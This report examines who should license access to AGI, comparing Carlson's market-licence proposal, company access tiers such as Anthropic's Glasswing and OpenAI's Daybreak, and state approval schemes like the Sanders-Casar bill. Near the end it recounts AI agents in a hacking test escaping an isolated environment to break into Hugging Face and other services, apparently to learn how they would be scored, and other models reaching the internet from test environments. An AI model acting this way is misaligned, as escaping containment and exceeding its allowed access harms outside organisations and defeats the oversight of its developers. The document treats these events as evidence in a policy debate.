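# Who should license access to AGI, and whether to restrict it like weapons of mass destruction

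## What a licence for AGI is, and the two kinds proposed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. A licence for AGI would be the permission someone needs to build such a system, keep a copy of it or use it. The technology's owner can grant a licence by contract, as software companies do for their products, or a government can grant one by law, as governments do for nuclear power stations. Supporters of licensing usually argue that AGI would be as dangerous as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons (the weapons of mass destruction, or WMD). Opponents usually reply that licences slow progress and turn away people who would have done no harm.

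There is no settled test for AGI. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, reviewed the definitions then in use and proposed a set of grades instead of a single threshold, based on how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* lists the grades as "No AI", emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. They help researchers compare systems, but a licensing office would still have to pick the grade at which its rules begin.

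The difficulty became a practical one on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He was judging his own company's product, and no agreed test could confirm or refute his claim. On the same day, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "artificial superintelligence", which usually means AI well beyond human ability. But Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines the term to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is roughly what others call AGI.

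Most practical proposals therefore apply to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and let customers send requests to the model. Others publish the weights, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone can download. Open access means that anyone can use a model without individual permission, and publishing the weights is its fullest form.

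### Contracts and permits

The word "licence" covers two different legal instruments, a contract and a permit. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) argues that developers should write conditions of use into their licences, and specifies that these are licences in the sense of a "legal contract" and not a "permit". A licence of the contract kind is a market licence. It needs an owner with exclusive rights over something, a person or firm that receives permission, a description of the thing, and any restrictions the owner wants on where, for how long and for what purposes it may be used. If the user breaks the terms, the owner has to find out and then sue for breach of contract or infringement of intellectual property.

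An owner who has kept the weights can cut off a customer's access, which is quicker than suing. OpenAI could do this with GPT-3, an early large language model, because it offered researchers access only through its own cloud service. An owner who has handed over a copy can only sue. Either way, the market licence depends on the state more than its name suggests, because governments created the property rights that the owner is licensing and their courts hear most of the disputes.

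A state licence is a permit for an activity that is unlawful without it, whatever buyer and seller have agreed, and the state imposes the penalties. The Sanders-Casar bill contains a strong version. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to approve advanced systems before deployment, and violations could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases, according to Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Companies could also lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit assets connected with a violation, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill was still in committee in November 2026.

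### What a licence can cover

"Licensing AGI" can mean control at any of several points, and a rule at one point may do nothing at the others.

Training is the earliest stage at which a government could require a licence. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model; Contractor and colleagues noted that even GPT-3 reportedly cost over $10 million. A government that licensed training would therefore have few applicants, and it could refuse them before a dangerous model existed. The Sanders-Casar bill would require authorisation at this stage. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill of July 2026, is weaker. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the government would license independent organisations to assess developers, and the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development in the face of an "imminent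 catastrophic risk". So a developer would not need permission before starting. The bill would still require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, write plans for severe risks and report incidents (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

A licence could also cover possession of the weights after training. A copy works as well as the original, so a thief or careless partner who has one needs nothing more from the developer. Release is a separate step, and the one the public notices. A developer may use a model internally for months before offering it to anyone. The Sanders-Casar bill would require separate approval for distribution and deployment.

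A popular model has millions of users, too many for any agency to interview. Controls on use therefore tend to be either very light (terms that the customer accepts with a click) or limited to a few models and a few trusted partners. Trusted partners are organisations that may use a restricted model before the general public or instead of it.

Lastly, a government can require a licence to export the specialised chips needed in large numbers to train and run frontier models. Chips are physical objects that cross borders, so they are easier to count than files, but still not easy to police. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, helped provide restricted chips to China. Members of Congress responded by pushing for stricter export controls.

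### Carlson's argument

Carlson (2019), in *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*, set market licensing against state licensing for AGI in particular. Kristen Carlson, of the neurosimulation group at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and Harvard Medical School, wrote the paper in February 2019, when the recent results worth citing were victories at Go, poker and the video game Dota 2. It proposes eleven conditions for safe AGI, most of which rely on a blockchain. The first condition is that people should get access to AGI technology by market licence, and the argument for it takes about a page:

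1. Technology licensing has two traditions, market transactions and control by the state.
2. Restriction of either kind has a price: progress may slow, and some people will lose access though nobody had a reason to exclude them.
3. AGI and many of its components are at least as dangerous as WMD, because an AGI would control those weapons and much else besides.
4. Somebody must therefore restrict access to the critical parts, by state, private or hybrid means.
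5. The market should do it.

The comparison with WMD supports restricting access to AGI, but it is not a reason to prefer a company to a ministry as the licensor. Carlson's wording at that point leaves the choice open. Carlson prefers markets for other reasons, mainly that they find solutions faster and that state control invites corruption. Most advocates of a government licence roughly accept the first four steps of the argument and reject the last. Advocates of open access reject an earlier step, either that AGI is dangerous or that the danger justifies restricting it.

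According to a table in the paper, without market licensing, state control leads to corrupt use or use that benefits a special interest, and free availability leads to unauthorised and immoral use. The table lists only the consequences of leaving each condition out, so it omits what can go wrong with market licensing and makes the choice look easier than it is.

Carlson's paper uses "AGI" to mean AI that exceeds human capabilities, a higher bar than the usual one, so its comparison with WMD does not automatically apply to the frontier models of 2026. The restrictions would also often apply to a component of AGI. The paper's main example is an algorithm that would let an AI reprogram itself, which is closer to a piece of knowledge than to a product sold to known customers.

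Carlson published a peer-reviewed version in *Big Data and Cognitive Computing* on 8 July 2019. The two anonymous referees asked mainly for clearer structure and presentation, and neither discussed the licensing argument. The journal version, which also appears in the collection *Artificial Superintelligence* (2019), describes state licensing as "coercively-controlled", a label not used in the February version.

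The paper is little known, but the choice it posed has become a practical one, because companies now hold models they consider too dangerous for general release, and legislators are arguing over whether the companies should decide. In December 2026, US government oversight still relied on an accord that technology executives had signed with President Trump in September. The accord is voluntary, and Democrats will have a chance to legislate when they take control of Congress in January, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

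### A hospital asks for access

Suppose a hospital's security team wants a model that finds software flaws, so the hospital can fix them before criminals use them. Such a model is dual-use because an attacker would want it for the same ability.

In a close real counterpart to this case, the AI company Anthropic gave a limited group of partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, under a programme named Project Glasswing, and withheld the model from the public. Anthropic claimed that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. TechTarget's *Health-ISAC* recounts some outside evidence from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which found that Mythos could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The attack would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record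 software to hospitals, used Mythos to test its own product and found that some configurations of its MyChart system could let someone view records without leaving a trace in the audit trail, according to PYMNTS's *Epic’s AI Security Test Exposes Untraceable Patient Data Access*.

**Under a market licence**, the hospital asks the company that owns the AGI for access, and the company's staff decide on whatever grounds it likes. For Mythos, Anthropic chose firms that manage critical software infrastructure, about 40 organisations by TechTarget's count and about 50 by another. A technology executive at Baptist Health South Florida complained that healthcare seemed to be missing from the list, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*. A hospital that is left out has no right of appeal, but it can lobby, try a rival company, or wait for its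 suppliers to pass on the benefit, as Epic's customers could.

The owner also writes the terms and can change them. Glasswing partners first signed confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic said the partners had wanted; in May, after a congressman asked the company to reconsider, it let them share cyber threat information with outsiders (*Anthropic allows Mythos users to share cyber threats*, Becker's Hospital Review). If the hospital breaks its terms, the company can cut it off or sue. These penalties work against a hospital, which is easy to find and has a reputation to protect, but much less well against strangers who get hold of the tool. Health-ISAC, through which health organisations share cyber threat warnings, points to Cobalt Strike, a legitimate product for simulating attacks. Criminals have abused it since 2012, and its owner, working with Microsoft and Health-ISAC, made real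 headway against the abuse only in 2023.

**Under a state licence**, a hospital's access depends on whom the state licenses. The Sanders-Casar bill, as Tom's Guide describes it, puts the duty on companies that develop or distribute advanced models. Both kinds of licence would then apply, because the hospital would have to wait for the government to approve the model and then persuade the company to sell. A government could also license users directly. An agency would then decide on grounds set by statute, perhaps the hospital's identity, its purpose and the security of its systems. The law could entitle a rejected hospital to reasons and an appeal, which a company does not ordinarily owe a customer it turns down. But a refusal would bind every supplier, so the hospital could not turn to another company. A breach would be an offence against the public, so the authorities could prosecute even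 if the model's owner had no complaint.

**Under open access**, the hospital can download the weights and use them without anyone's approval, and it can keep its confidential code in-house. The model's owner may set conditions of use but cannot recall the copies, and in practice the main restraint is ordinary criminal law against hacking. The hospital's attackers can download the same file just as soon. According to *Anthropic's Mythos could amplify healthcare cyberattacks*, in Becker's Hospital Review, Health-ISAC and the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics expect tools of this kind to reach open-source platforms eventually. They also reported that people with limited security training had used Mythos to produce working exploits overnight.

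### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about how dangerous access is. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the means they already had. The comparison with WMD looks strained if the hospital's model only saves time for people who could break in anyway, but more reasonable if it lets a beginner do what a specialist can.

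People who agree on the danger can still disagree about whether restriction works. Scott Dresen, who runs information security at Corewell Health in Michigan, told Becker's that his organisation assumes these capabilities will become broadly accessible and plans accordingly. If he is right, a licence can only delay broad access, and its value depends on how long the delay lasts and what defenders do in that time.

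Carlson conceded at the outset that licensing would slow research and leave some harmless applicants, including hospitals, without access. Licensing also requires someone with the power to refuse. A company that grants licences has products to sell and rivals to keep out. A government has its own uses for a powerful model, and firms will lobby the officials who issue the licences.

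## The case for letting owners license AGI by contract

The case for market licences starts with the risk of relying on a single licensor. Anyone who bribes, hacks or takes over the one authority that controls AGI also controls AGI. Carlson argues that corruption "across the board" is less likely if many private owners each hold part of the technology, because an attacker has to win over most of them. Her example of a central authority's weakness is the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union, helped by its spies, tested one in August 1949.

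Carlson's second reason is speed. She believes that competing firms usually find solutions faster than a central state body, and that public programmes also improve when they have private rivals. She cites the Human Genome Project and space exploration as examples. Both support a mix of public and private effort at least as well as they support a private market alone. They are also examples of discovery, whereas a licensor's main job is deciding whom to refuse, and a company can be very good at inventing things but bad at making those decisions.

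The third reason is Carlson's warning to developers that state seizure of AI technology is "inevitable" unless scientists and companies set up their own system for safe AGI first. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, then restored access to one of them for more than 100 organisations, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations*. The government intervened even though Anthropic already had a private access scheme, but that scheme was much looser than the system Carlson had in mind.

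### Carlson's ledger

Suppose a laboratory writes an algorithm that lets an AI reprogram itself. Under Carlson's mechanism, the laboratory licenses the algorithm to other developers instead of publishing it or keeping it secret, and those developers license their own components in return.

To do this, the laboratory encrypts the algorithm, gives it a unique identification code and puts it on a permissioned ledger. The ledger is a shared record kept on many computers. Participants must agree on each new entry, and nobody can secretly change an old one. A permissioned ledger admits only approved parties, unlike Bitcoin's, which is open to the public.

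A developer that wants the algorithm first proves its identity, using cryptographic keys and more than one kind of login check. An automated contract (a program that carries out its own terms) then releases the algorithm if the conditions are met. Carlson suggests that the contract might require the consent of two thirds, or even all, of the signatories of a statement such as the Asilomar AI Principles. That statement had 1,273 signatories from the field when she wrote, so two thirds would be 849. The contract could also require a record of safety tests. Permission to use the algorithm would be separate from permission to alter its code.

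From then on the ledger logs every use, so the participants can trace a misuse or a fault to a particular user or part. If a developer breaks the terms, the component can stay off or shut itself down. The other participants can also stop supplying the violator with technology, computing time or anything else, which Carlson calls "social ostracism". In one version, developers would have to buy server time with a special digital token that would not work for buyers who were ignoring the safety agreements.

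She wants the arrangement to outlast humans' ability to supervise it. AGIs would license technology from people and later from one another. A new generation could not start until many existing AGIs agreed to release the components it needed.

Most of these controls work only before the component leaves its owner's hands. After that, the ledger still shows who received permission, but it cannot delete a file from somebody's computer. A remote shut-off works only while the component keeps checking the ledger, and anyone who can alter the code can remove that check. Carlson's scheme deliberately gives some developers that ability, since one of its two access levels is permission to modify. She concedes in a table of dangers that some malicious uses have no solution if the means is already available.

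Because AGI can be copied, spreading it among many owners also makes theft easier, even as it makes capture harder. An attacker would have to reach most of a hundred licensors to corrupt the system, but could steal a component that a hundred developers hold from a single careless one. Soviet intelligence stole secrets from the Manhattan Project by recruiting a few insiders, without taking over the project. Spreading the technology would not have this drawback if each owner held only a fragment that is useless alone. Carlson wants to divide power in this way, and compares it to letting nobody hold all the nuclear launch codes. But each launch needs a new order, while a model's weights keep working once a thief has put them together.

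### Central access and conditions of use

A simpler arrangement avoids the problem because the provider never hands over a copy of the system. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a report on how criminals and hostile states might use AI, calls this central access licensing. The provider can limit how fast each customer uses the system, which hinders large-scale abuse, and can forbid malicious use in its terms, which gives it clear grounds to sue. OpenAI's cloud service for GPT-3 worked in much the same way. Carlson cites the report for its list of dangers but does not take up this remedy.

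A behavioural-use licence is meant to give the developer some control over a model after handing over a copy. The developer lists forbidden uses, as Contractor and colleagues proposed, and requires anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, to attach the same list. BigScience, an international research collaboration, released its language model BLOOM on such terms in 2022. Honest users can see from the licence which uses are forbidden, and the developer has a legal claim against a company that ignores the terms. The licence does little to stop someone who downloads the model and misuses it in private, because the developer cannot see what happens on that person's computer.

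The access schemes of 2026 combine the two ideas. The company keeps the weights on machines it controls or on its cloud partners' machines, writes conditions of use, and checks who the customer is, which neither earlier form needed.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began in April 2026 with about 50 partners. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven of them as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The company offered the whole group up to $100 million of free use. It argued that defenders needed a head start because similar abilities would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely.

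On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join the project, provided they met the company's security requirements. The new partners came from more than 15 countries and from sectors neglected in the first round, such as power, water and healthcare, according to SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release*. Anthropic chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it favours large suppliers over the many small organisations that use their products.

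Partners used the head start to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). More than 33,000 of the flaws were high or critical severity. The figures come from Anthropic, which says they are probably too low because only some partners supplied data.

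Anthropic widened access again in August. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that business customers could run a newer Mythos model inside Claude Security, which scans their code and suggests repairs. On 6 October the company merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, to which any security team can apply, and placed the old Glasswing members in the top tier.

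In April the licence gave access to a model that was withheld from the public, but by November it gave access to a version of the public model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2, which goes to vetted organisations, and the publicly available Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has additional safeguards that block or limit risky work, so anyone who can bypass Fable's safeguards can do that work without a licence.

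Anthropic tested the tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5, another of its models, ten simulated cyber operations and five attempts at each. Help Net Security reports that when the user had no special access, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the lowest tier of access, they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With the middle tier, they stopped none, and the model completed 34. On this sort of task, the lowest tier therefore reduces the safeguards' protection modestly, while the middle tier removes nearly all of it.

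### Daybreak and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak, has had two tiers since 10 August 2026. Blue is for defensive work, and Red is for people who attack systems with the owner's permission to test them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the same reason as Anthropic, that trusted defenders should have the tools before attackers use them at scale. OpenAI also released a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to Red users. In OpenAI's own test, that model complied with 95.0% of requests for advanced work such as chaining several flaws into one attack, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% for Sol with Blue access.

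OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra. Before the model's release in September, the company limited its full cyber features to a small group of "alpha testers", which included the US government and some companies in its trusted access programme. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to name the testers but said it would widen access through Blue once it was confident in how the model behaved. By late November it had not done so. Blue users could use Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, but with the same safeguards as everyone else. Only Red gave users more access, and the specialised GPT-6 Cyber required approval beyond Red.

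### What the companies check

Both companies require applicants to show who they are, what work they do and how well they protect their accounts. The table compares the terms of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* in early December with OpenAI's terms in late November.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity, a description of the work, secure logins | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real |
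| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Proof of a security programme or testing credentials, staff background checks, company-controlled devices | Authorised test attacks and writing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, with up to 25 users | Close review with the US government, proof of authority to test the system | Test attacks on power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
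| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adult individuals | Identity, intended use, a physical security key for individuals | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger verification | Specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals from Astra |

A hospital that Anthropic passed over in April could apply for Defense Access in December. An administrator would give the hospital's legal name, address and registration number, verify its identity, describe the security team's work and confirm that staff use secure logins. Anthropic aimed to answer within two days. If the hospital relied on an outside firm to test its defences, that firm would also have to apply, and would need a second approval before using the model for clients.

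Anthropic bars everyone on its programme from some activities, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. OpenAI warns that buying its services does not guarantee a place on Daybreak.

Both companies can take access away quickly. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies, and treats serving customers without approval as grounds for removal. By default it keeps records of Mythos users' activity for 30 days to check for misuse. An organisation that exceeds its user limit on Anthropic's developer platform loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

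Rejected applicants have little recourse. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days. In August, OpenAI did not let people who failed its verification retry or appeal, and its support staff could not explain or overturn a result.

Anthropic has changed its terms several times since the October merger. It first aimed to decide every application within seven business days. By December the target was two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, where high demand was causing delays. It had also begun accepting applications from firms that wanted to build the models into defensive products, provided the firms' customers could not instruct the model directly. It had announced that Defense Access would stop accepting long-lived software passwords, which thieves can reuse, from 15 December.

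In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons it might refuse an organisation. They included the risk that a government could compel the organisation to hand over its access, and having mainly military, intelligence or police customers. The December version left the list out, which made the scheme harder to understand from outside, and told rejected applicants to come back with stronger evidence.

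This record supports Carlson's claim about speed better than it supports her ledger. In six months Anthropic went from about 50 hand-picked partners to a public application form, and it adjusted the rules as it learned who was applying. A legislature would have struggled to amend a statute that often. But because the rules are so easy to change, an applicant cannot rely on today's rules still applying next month.

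### Objections and replies

A contract binds only the people who sign it, so Anthropic's terms don't bind a rival company, a foreign laboratory or a thief with a copy of the weights. Supporters can reply that a market licence is still useful if it limits access for a while. SC Media reported that Anthropic predicted in June that other companies could release comparable models with fewer restrictions within six to twelve months, so by its own estimate the head start could end between December 2026 and June 2027. The flaws that Glasswing partners found in the meantime are the best evidence that the delay was worthwhile. But a flaw is dangerous until someone repairs it, and Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular warned that software suppliers with access to Mythos might issue fixes faster than their customers could install them.

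Enforcement is the next difficulty, because a lawsuit costs money and needs a defendant whom a court can reach. Companies that host their own models can usually cut a customer off instead, so they depend mainly on getting the identity check right. In August, OpenAI corrected what it called its own error in its verification process, removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue, and told those it had contacted that they would have to reapply. A company can therefore fix a mistake quickly without going to court, but people who may have done nothing wrong can suddenly lose access. If someone steals the weights, identity checks can't stop them from using the model, and the company again needs a defendant it can sue.

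The complaint that nobody licenses the licensor is harder to answer. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described a new centre of power in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. Supporters of the market reply that a refused customer can go to a competitor, and this does protect a hospital. It doesn't protect an independent researcher who tests systems by attacking them, because both companies reserve their best tools for organisations. Both may be right about the risk, since an individual is harder to vet than a firm, but the researcher has nobody to appeal to.

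Outside supervision would help. In April Anthropic said that an independent third-party body might be best placed to run large security projects like Glasswing in the long term. In December the company still ran the programme and made the decisions on the two lower tiers. It reviewed applicants for the highest tier together with the US government, which makes that tier a hybrid, closer to a state licence than Carlson would want. A company could also use its access terms against commercial rivals, which a government could do only indirectly.

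The last objection is that competition, which Carlson counts as an advantage, makes a company that refuses customers lose money to one that accepts them. Fortune reported that OpenAI sees sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue, so OpenAI wants the business of the same applicants whose trustworthiness it judges. Anthropic's prediction about less restricted rivals also gives every company a reason to loosen its own rules before the others do.

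OpenAI and Anthropic both widened access during 2026, saying that defenders needed it. That was probably true, but wider access also helped sales. Yet OpenAI kept Astra's cyber features from Blue users for months after promising to extend them, and Anthropic still excludes individuals from its upper tiers. So the pressure to sell has not removed every restriction, at least at two companies that have staked some of their reputation on being careful. A company with less reputation at stake might not keep such restrictions.

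Carlson's two-thirds vote was meant to address this problem by preventing any developer from releasing a dangerous component until most of the others had agreed. Anthropic and OpenAI have no such arrangement. Each can release a model or loosen its safeguards without asking the other, and an agreement between them to hold products back might cause legal problems under competition law.

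## The case for requiring a government licence

A law could impose the rule that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot safely agree on between themselves, and it would bind their rivals too. If every developer must exercise restraint to operate legally, a careful developer no longer loses customers to a careless one.

AI companies can drop their voluntary safety promises, but they could not drop a licence condition in the same way. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Sanders's office, lists three such promises. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause or delay new models if they outpaced its safeguards, and OpenAI and Meta made similar statements in 2025. The bill's two sponsors complained that none of the companies had taken "meaningful steps" to back up these promises. This is slightly unfair to OpenAI, which announced a two-week pause in some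 of its training in August 2026, according to Axios. But Anthropic had dropped its promise in February, when Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The people who gain from a release also differ from the people it may hurt. In a hypothetical case, a company expects to earn $2 billion by releasing a model, and there is a 1% chance that somebody will use it to cause $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so society should expect a net loss from the release. But if the company has $100 billion in assets, it cannot pay more than that, whatever a court orders. Its own expected loss is at most $1 billion, so it still expects to gain at least $1 billion from the release.

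Lawsuits therefore deter a company only up to the point of bankruptcy, whereas a licence lets the government weigh the full $5 billion in damage before it happens. The argument is much weaker for smaller harms. If a model helps a fraudster steal $10,000, the victim can sue and the company can pay, so there is less need for a licence.

Supporters of a state licence also object to a private company making the decision at all. Most of the people at risk from a dangerous model are not its customers, so they cannot put pressure on the company by withholding purchases. A legislature debates a licensing law in public, courts can review the agency's decisions, and citizens can vote out the politicians responsible, whereas Anthropic can rewrite its rules on access without asking anyone. A licence would therefore give the public more say in these decisions, though an agency would not necessarily make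 better ones than Anthropic.

### How approval regulation works

Approval regulation keeps a product off the market until a regulator accepts the evidence that it is safe enough. The usual models are drug and aircraft regulation.

An American drug company has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) twice. Before it gives an experimental drug to people, it submits its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trials, and it may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. After the trials, it applies to sell the drug, and this time it must wait for approval. An AI regulator could likewise require one application before training and another before release, and could decide for each whether the developer may proceed unless the regulator objects or must wait for approval.

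The applicant produces the evidence and pays for it. A drug company usually first tests a drug's safety in a small group, then tries different doses in a larger one, and finally compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. An aircraft maker agrees with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on the standards for its design, then shows by calculation, ground tests and flights that the design meets them. Any failure that would cause a catastrophe on an airliner must be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The developer of a frontier model would presumably submit the results of testing whether the model helps people build weapons or break into computers, the results of attempts to bypass its safeguards, and an account of how the company protects the weights.

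Next, the regulator checks the applicant's work. FDA staff reanalyse trial data and inspect laboratories and factories, and FAA pilots fly new aircraft themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos Preview was roughly similar, but no law required Anthropic to wait for a passing result.

Approval usually comes with conditions. The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, with set doses and warnings, and can restrict a risky drug to certified doctors. An AI agency could approve a hacking model for hospitals and other vetted defenders but not for the general public. That would make something like Anthropic's access tiers a legal requirement.

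After approval, drug companies must report serious side effects, and aircraft owners must carry out the repairs that the FAA orders. Regulators can also withdraw approval. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, and did not clear it to fly again until November 2020. An AI licensing agency could similarly suspend a model that runs on machines the developer controls. It could not recall published weights, so it would probably require developers to keep the weights of the most dangerous models secret as a condition of approval.

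The comparison with drugs and aircraft makes AI regulation look stronger than it is, because the first AI licences would rest on much weaker evidence than an airliner's certificate does. A drug treats a named disease and an aircraft carries passengers, so the regulator knows what the product is meant to do and can measure how often it fails. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and nobody can give its rate of catastrophic failure per hour of use.

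### The proposals of 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made licensing a mainstream idea when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. He asked for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, as quoted in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, soon expressed a similar view. Both men worked for companies that could afford to comply with licensing rules that smaller competitors might not be able to afford.

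Tom Wheeler, who wrote the Brookings article, had chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. He accepted the agency and safety standards that Altman proposed but rejected the licences. In his experience, a broadcasting licence was meant to protect the public but ended up protecting the holder's business. He wanted an expert agency to set standards for everyone who offers AI, instead of a few large companies.

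*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave the fullest early account of what a regulator would need to do. Several of its contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. It identified three features that make frontier models hard to regulate: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model they have deployed, and the abilities spread quickly once someone publishes or steals the model. It proposed setting safety standards, requiring developers to register and report to the government so that officials can anticipate new developments, and giving an authority the means to enforce the standards.

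The paper presented licensing as one means of enforcement. It would reserve licences for the riskiest activities, where weaker rules looked inadequate, and it warned against requiring them for the models of 2023. That caution mattered less by 2026, when the developers themselves were withholding models they considered too dangerous for general release.

Law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale (2024) support licensing for a different reason, which is to prevent AI from treating people unfairly. Their *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* proposes "unlawfulness by default" for certain systems. A developer would have to show beforehand that its system is accurate and lawful and does not discriminate against people or manipulate them. At present, a person harmed by a system usually has to prove afterwards that it failed to meet such standards, often without access to it.

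The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. When neither side can show whether a model would help a terrorist, the model can be released if the government has to prove danger, but not if the developer has to prove safety. Evidence about a new kind of model is usually poor, so the choice of rule would by itself decide many cases. But no developer can prove that a general-purpose model will never do harm, so to avoid banning such models altogether, the law would have to specify how much evidence of safety is enough.

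### Why license development as well as release

In July 2026, models did serious damage without any help from outsiders, whose misuse of models is the usual argument for controlling release. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. The agents escaped a supposedly isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents had also accessed four other publicly available services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

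METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined it. They appeared to be trying mainly to learn how the test would be scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its August technical report and Fortune.

A licence required only for public release would not have covered this, because the agents were running in the company's own test. It would also miss a developer that keeps a powerful model private and uses it to design a stronger one. Casar said the bill he and Sanders wrote targets this kind of "recursive self-improvement", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A private model could also be stolen before any regulator had examined it.

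Another reason to start licensing early is that a developer that has already spent billions of dollars on training will fight hard against a refusal, and officials will feel the pressure. Refusing the same project at the planning stage wastes less of the developer's money and puts less pressure on officials.

Before training, though, there is no model to examine, so the agency would have to judge the developer. It would ask how much computation the developer plans to use, how it will isolate the model, when it will pause training to run tests and who can shut the project down. The FDA similarly reviews plans for drug trials, but it also has results from animal tests. An AI regulator might have only the record of the developer's previous model, and dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in the next one.

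A development licence alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. The agents escaped during a safety evaluation, and a licensing agency would require more of these evaluations. MeriTalk also reports that Anthropic's models reached the internet from evaluation environments run by third parties and got into the systems of three organisations, while a Meta model hacked another company after somebody set up a test wrongly. Independent testing is a standard part of approval regulation, but here it gave models more places to escape from. To be useful, the licence would have to set rules for the tests themselves, including rules on testers' network connections and a requirement to monitor the agents while they run.

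### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. The act is the most demanding licensing proposal before Congress. It would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily pause advanced AI, and create an approval system that would begin once the pause ended.

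The House bill generally defines an advanced system as one whose training used at least 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (adapt through extra training) a system above the threshold, or deploy one that was not already on the market.

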